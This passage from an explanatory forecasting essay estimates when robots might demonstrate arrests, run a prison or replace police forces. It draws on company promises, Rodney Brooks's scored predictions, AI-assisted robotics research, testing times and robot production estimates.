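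| January 2026 | Optimus on sale to the public by the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| December 2025 | Foundation to build 10,000 robots in 2026 and 40,000 in 2027 | About ten deployed by September 2026 |

In April 2024, Tesla's first deliveries of its Optimus robot to outside customers were supposedly at most 20 months away, but in January 2026, sales to the public were still up to 23 months away. The two promises concern different customers, but outside sales had evidently come no closer after 21 months of work. Fortune (2026) reports that Musk has said Optimus will one day make up 80% of Tesla's value, which gives him a large financial interest in optimism.

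Independent forecasters had already discounted his dates. In December 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will "Tesla Bots" be available to US consumers?* (2021) was March 2029. Pathak now calls many of Foundation's earlier goals "pretty ambitious". His 12-to-18-month target deserves little weight, especially because the company ran out of money for wages.

### How the sceptics have done

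Brooks has published dated predictions since 2018 and scores them every year, which few forecasters do. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counts two robotics predictions as correct 18 months before their deadline. He had said that before 2028 no robot would give elderly people physical help with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, and none would carry parcels from a van into a house. In mid-2026 he still knew of no solid demonstration of either. The first is especially relevant to arrests, because it involves lifting and steadying a person who wants the help, while a person being arrested may resist.

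His record is good, but the test is lenient. A prediction that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year can fail only if it happens sooner, so someone who had written 2100 beside every item would have done even better. He also decides what counts as a predicted event happening. For example, he says Waymo hasn't delivered the driverless taxi that companies promised, because people still help the cars remotely. That standard is right for a robot police force, whose remote helpers could refuse orders, though it may seem harsh for a taxi service.

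Some of Brooks's claims about humanoids date quickly. In January 2026 he listed shortcomings that would make many companies' promises implausible, including batteries that last minutes and robots that can't recharge themselves. By then UBTech's Walker S2 could change its own battery, and Figure's older robot had worked for months at BMW. Brooks admits that he did not foresee how fast launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket would grow, from a total of 46 to 582 in eight years. About half of those launches were for SpaceX itself, and a state that built robots for its own police would likewise not have to wait for outside customers.

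Other sceptics have been clearly wrong. State of AI, an annual report that scores its own predictions, predicted that investment in humanoid robots would fall, but it rose from $1.4 billion in 2024 to roughly $3 billion in 2025. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later. They predicted about 13%, but the best score was 50%.

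The economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane's scepticism about self-driving cars was badly wrong about the first demonstration but much less wrong about a service that people could use. Their book *The New Division of Labor* (2004) gave turning left across oncoming traffic as an example of something very hard to program. Six years later Google announced that its self-driving cars had covered 140,000 miles, with people ready to take over. The public could not ride without a safety driver until about 2020, and then only around Phoenix.

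### How AI research could shorten the wait

Robots could be ready earlier than all these forecasts suggest if AI systems take over much of the research. Better learning methods, simulators and designs come largely from thinking, programming and calculation. If AI could do this work as well as human researchers, a company could run thousands of copies of it. The copies might find a way for robots to learn from far less data, as the human brain does, or build a simulator in which cloth and skin behave realistically. They could also test thousands of robot hand designs before anyone built one.

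Language models can already help with some of the work of training and programming robots. In *Eureka* (2023), researchers from NVIDIA and several universities had a language model write the rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks. Its rewards produced better results than those written by human experts on 83% of the tasks. A 2024 follow-up used a similar method to train a real quadruped to balance on a yoga ball. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), two teams of employees with no robotics background tried to make a quadruped fetch a beach ball. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with access to Claude took about half as long. Anthropic sells Claude, and a comparison of two small teams can't establish the size of the effect.

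Learning methods for manual work are improving too. Epoch AI, a research institute, reports early evidence that adapting a broadly trained model now works better than training one from scratch for each task. It notes that every leading company attempting the hardest household and industrial tasks uses a broadly trained model. Generalist's August 2026 model, which can attempt a simple task after one demonstration, is consistent with this.

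Better software may not be enough if robots' bodies are inadequate. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses whether thousands of usable robot bodies might already exist when capable AI arrives, or whether those bodies might lack the necessary thumbs and sense of touch. Teleoperation offers an inexpensive test of the bodies, because a person controls the robot. If skilled operators could use today's robots to handcuff a struggling volunteer, better AI might soon do the same. There seems to be no published test of this kind. A failure would be harder to interpret, since operators also have to cope with delay and can't feel what the robot touches.

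### What still takes calendar time

Suppose a police robot needs six years of thinking and computing and four years of building and physical testing, one after the other. If AI makes the thinking and computing s times faster, the total is

6 / s + 4 years.

If a 10-year project includes 4 years of physical work, doing the rest ten times faster would cut the total to 4.6 years, and even doing the rest instantly would leave 4. The argument for a short wait therefore depends heavily on how far engineers can reduce the physical work.

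Using more robots would shorten some of the testing. To be 95% confident that a robot averages at least 1,000 hours between failures, engineers need about 3,000 hours of operation without a failure. A hundred robots running at once could finish that in 30 hours. But this test would miss a gear that wears out after 5,000 hours, because a robot running 20 hours a day takes 250 days to reach that point. Engineers can speed up wear with heavier loads and higher temperatures, though that may cause different faults from ordinary use.

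Tests on people are harder to speed up. To show with 95% confidence that a robot seriously injures fewer than one person in 10,000 arrests, a police force would need about 30,000 trial arrests without a serious injury. Fifty robots making 20 arrests a day each could finish in a month. Finding enough volunteers would probably take longer, and so would redesigning the robot after each injury. A regime that didn't care about injuries could skip these trials.

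Once a robot design is finished, factories still have to be built to produce it. Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that China can build a robot factory in 6 to 9 months at best, while most Western countries need two years or more. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gears that trade a motor's speed for torque. The world's current output would supply about 500,000 humanoids a year if no other industry used any. Dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers each robot needs, which would lower the limit to about 170,000 robots a year.

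Denain and Rivière then suppose that robots become able to do most manual work and that demand surges at the end of 2027. They think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. By the earlier estimates of staffing and availability, about 900,000 robots could cover the posts of all China's police, which would take four to seven months to make at that rate. These figures are for an expansion run by people. Capable robots could speed it up by helping to build factories and more robots.

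Operators also need time to train, and commanders need time to learn which jobs their robots fail at. Ukraine's ground-robot missions grew rapidly during 2026, which shows that both can happen quickly in an emergency.

### Three milestones

Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, argues that research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change proceed at very different speeds, and that people make bad predictions by confusing them. A commenter on his essay suggested that buyers separate a successful demonstration, repeatable operation and a rollout to other sites. For enforcers, the three milestones would be:

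1. **Demonstration:** a robot restrains and handcuffs a resisting volunteer, with nobody else touching them.
2. **Reliable work in one setting:** robots do all the guards' work in one prison for a year, with no human guard on call.
3. **A replacement force:** a state has enough robots, spare parts and trained staff to do without most of its human enforcers across a city or country.

The time between milestones varies greatly. Brooks first heard a talk about a self-driving car on a German motorway in 1987, 33 years before the driverless service in Phoenix. Small attack drones spread much faster. Denain and Rivière note that production for the war in Ukraine started in small workshops and grew to more than 2 million drones a year. Those drones didn't have to be safe around people, and many needed to work only once.

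| Forecast | Date | Relevant milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation fields robots with the US military | 2027 to early 2028 | At most reliable work, and probably only carrying supplies |
| Equipment for Chinese building assaults becomes available | 2030–2035 | Between demonstration and reliable work, alongside soldiers |
| Humanoids may be practical on the battlefield (Davis) | 2031–2036 | Reliable work in combat |
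| A robot that learns from video costs under $20,000 (Metaculus, 74%) | Before 2030 | Makes a replacement force affordable, if the robot is capable enough |
| Makers reach 1.5–3 million humanoids a year (Denain and Rivière) | End of 2030, if demand surges in 2027 | Supplies a replacement force, assuming capable robots |
| Robot hands remain far worse than human ones (Brooks) | Beyond 2036 | Probably delays reliable arrests, but not necessarily a demonstration |
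| Humanoids match people at all manual work (Brooks) | Not within decades | More than a replacement force would need |

A single date also leaves out differences between tasks. Police robots already watch road junctions every day, and American police first killed a suspect with a robot in 2016, but no robot seems to have publicly reached the demonstration milestone for arrests.

Even for arrests alone, one date can't express what a forecaster believes. Suppose she gives a 60% chance of a demonstration by 2030. If that happens, she gives a 50% chance of reliable work by 2035, and if that happens too, a 50% chance of a replacement force by 2040. The chance that all three happen on schedule is

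0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 15%.

A forecaster can consistently predict that robots will probably arrest somebody by 2030 but probably won't replace the police by then.
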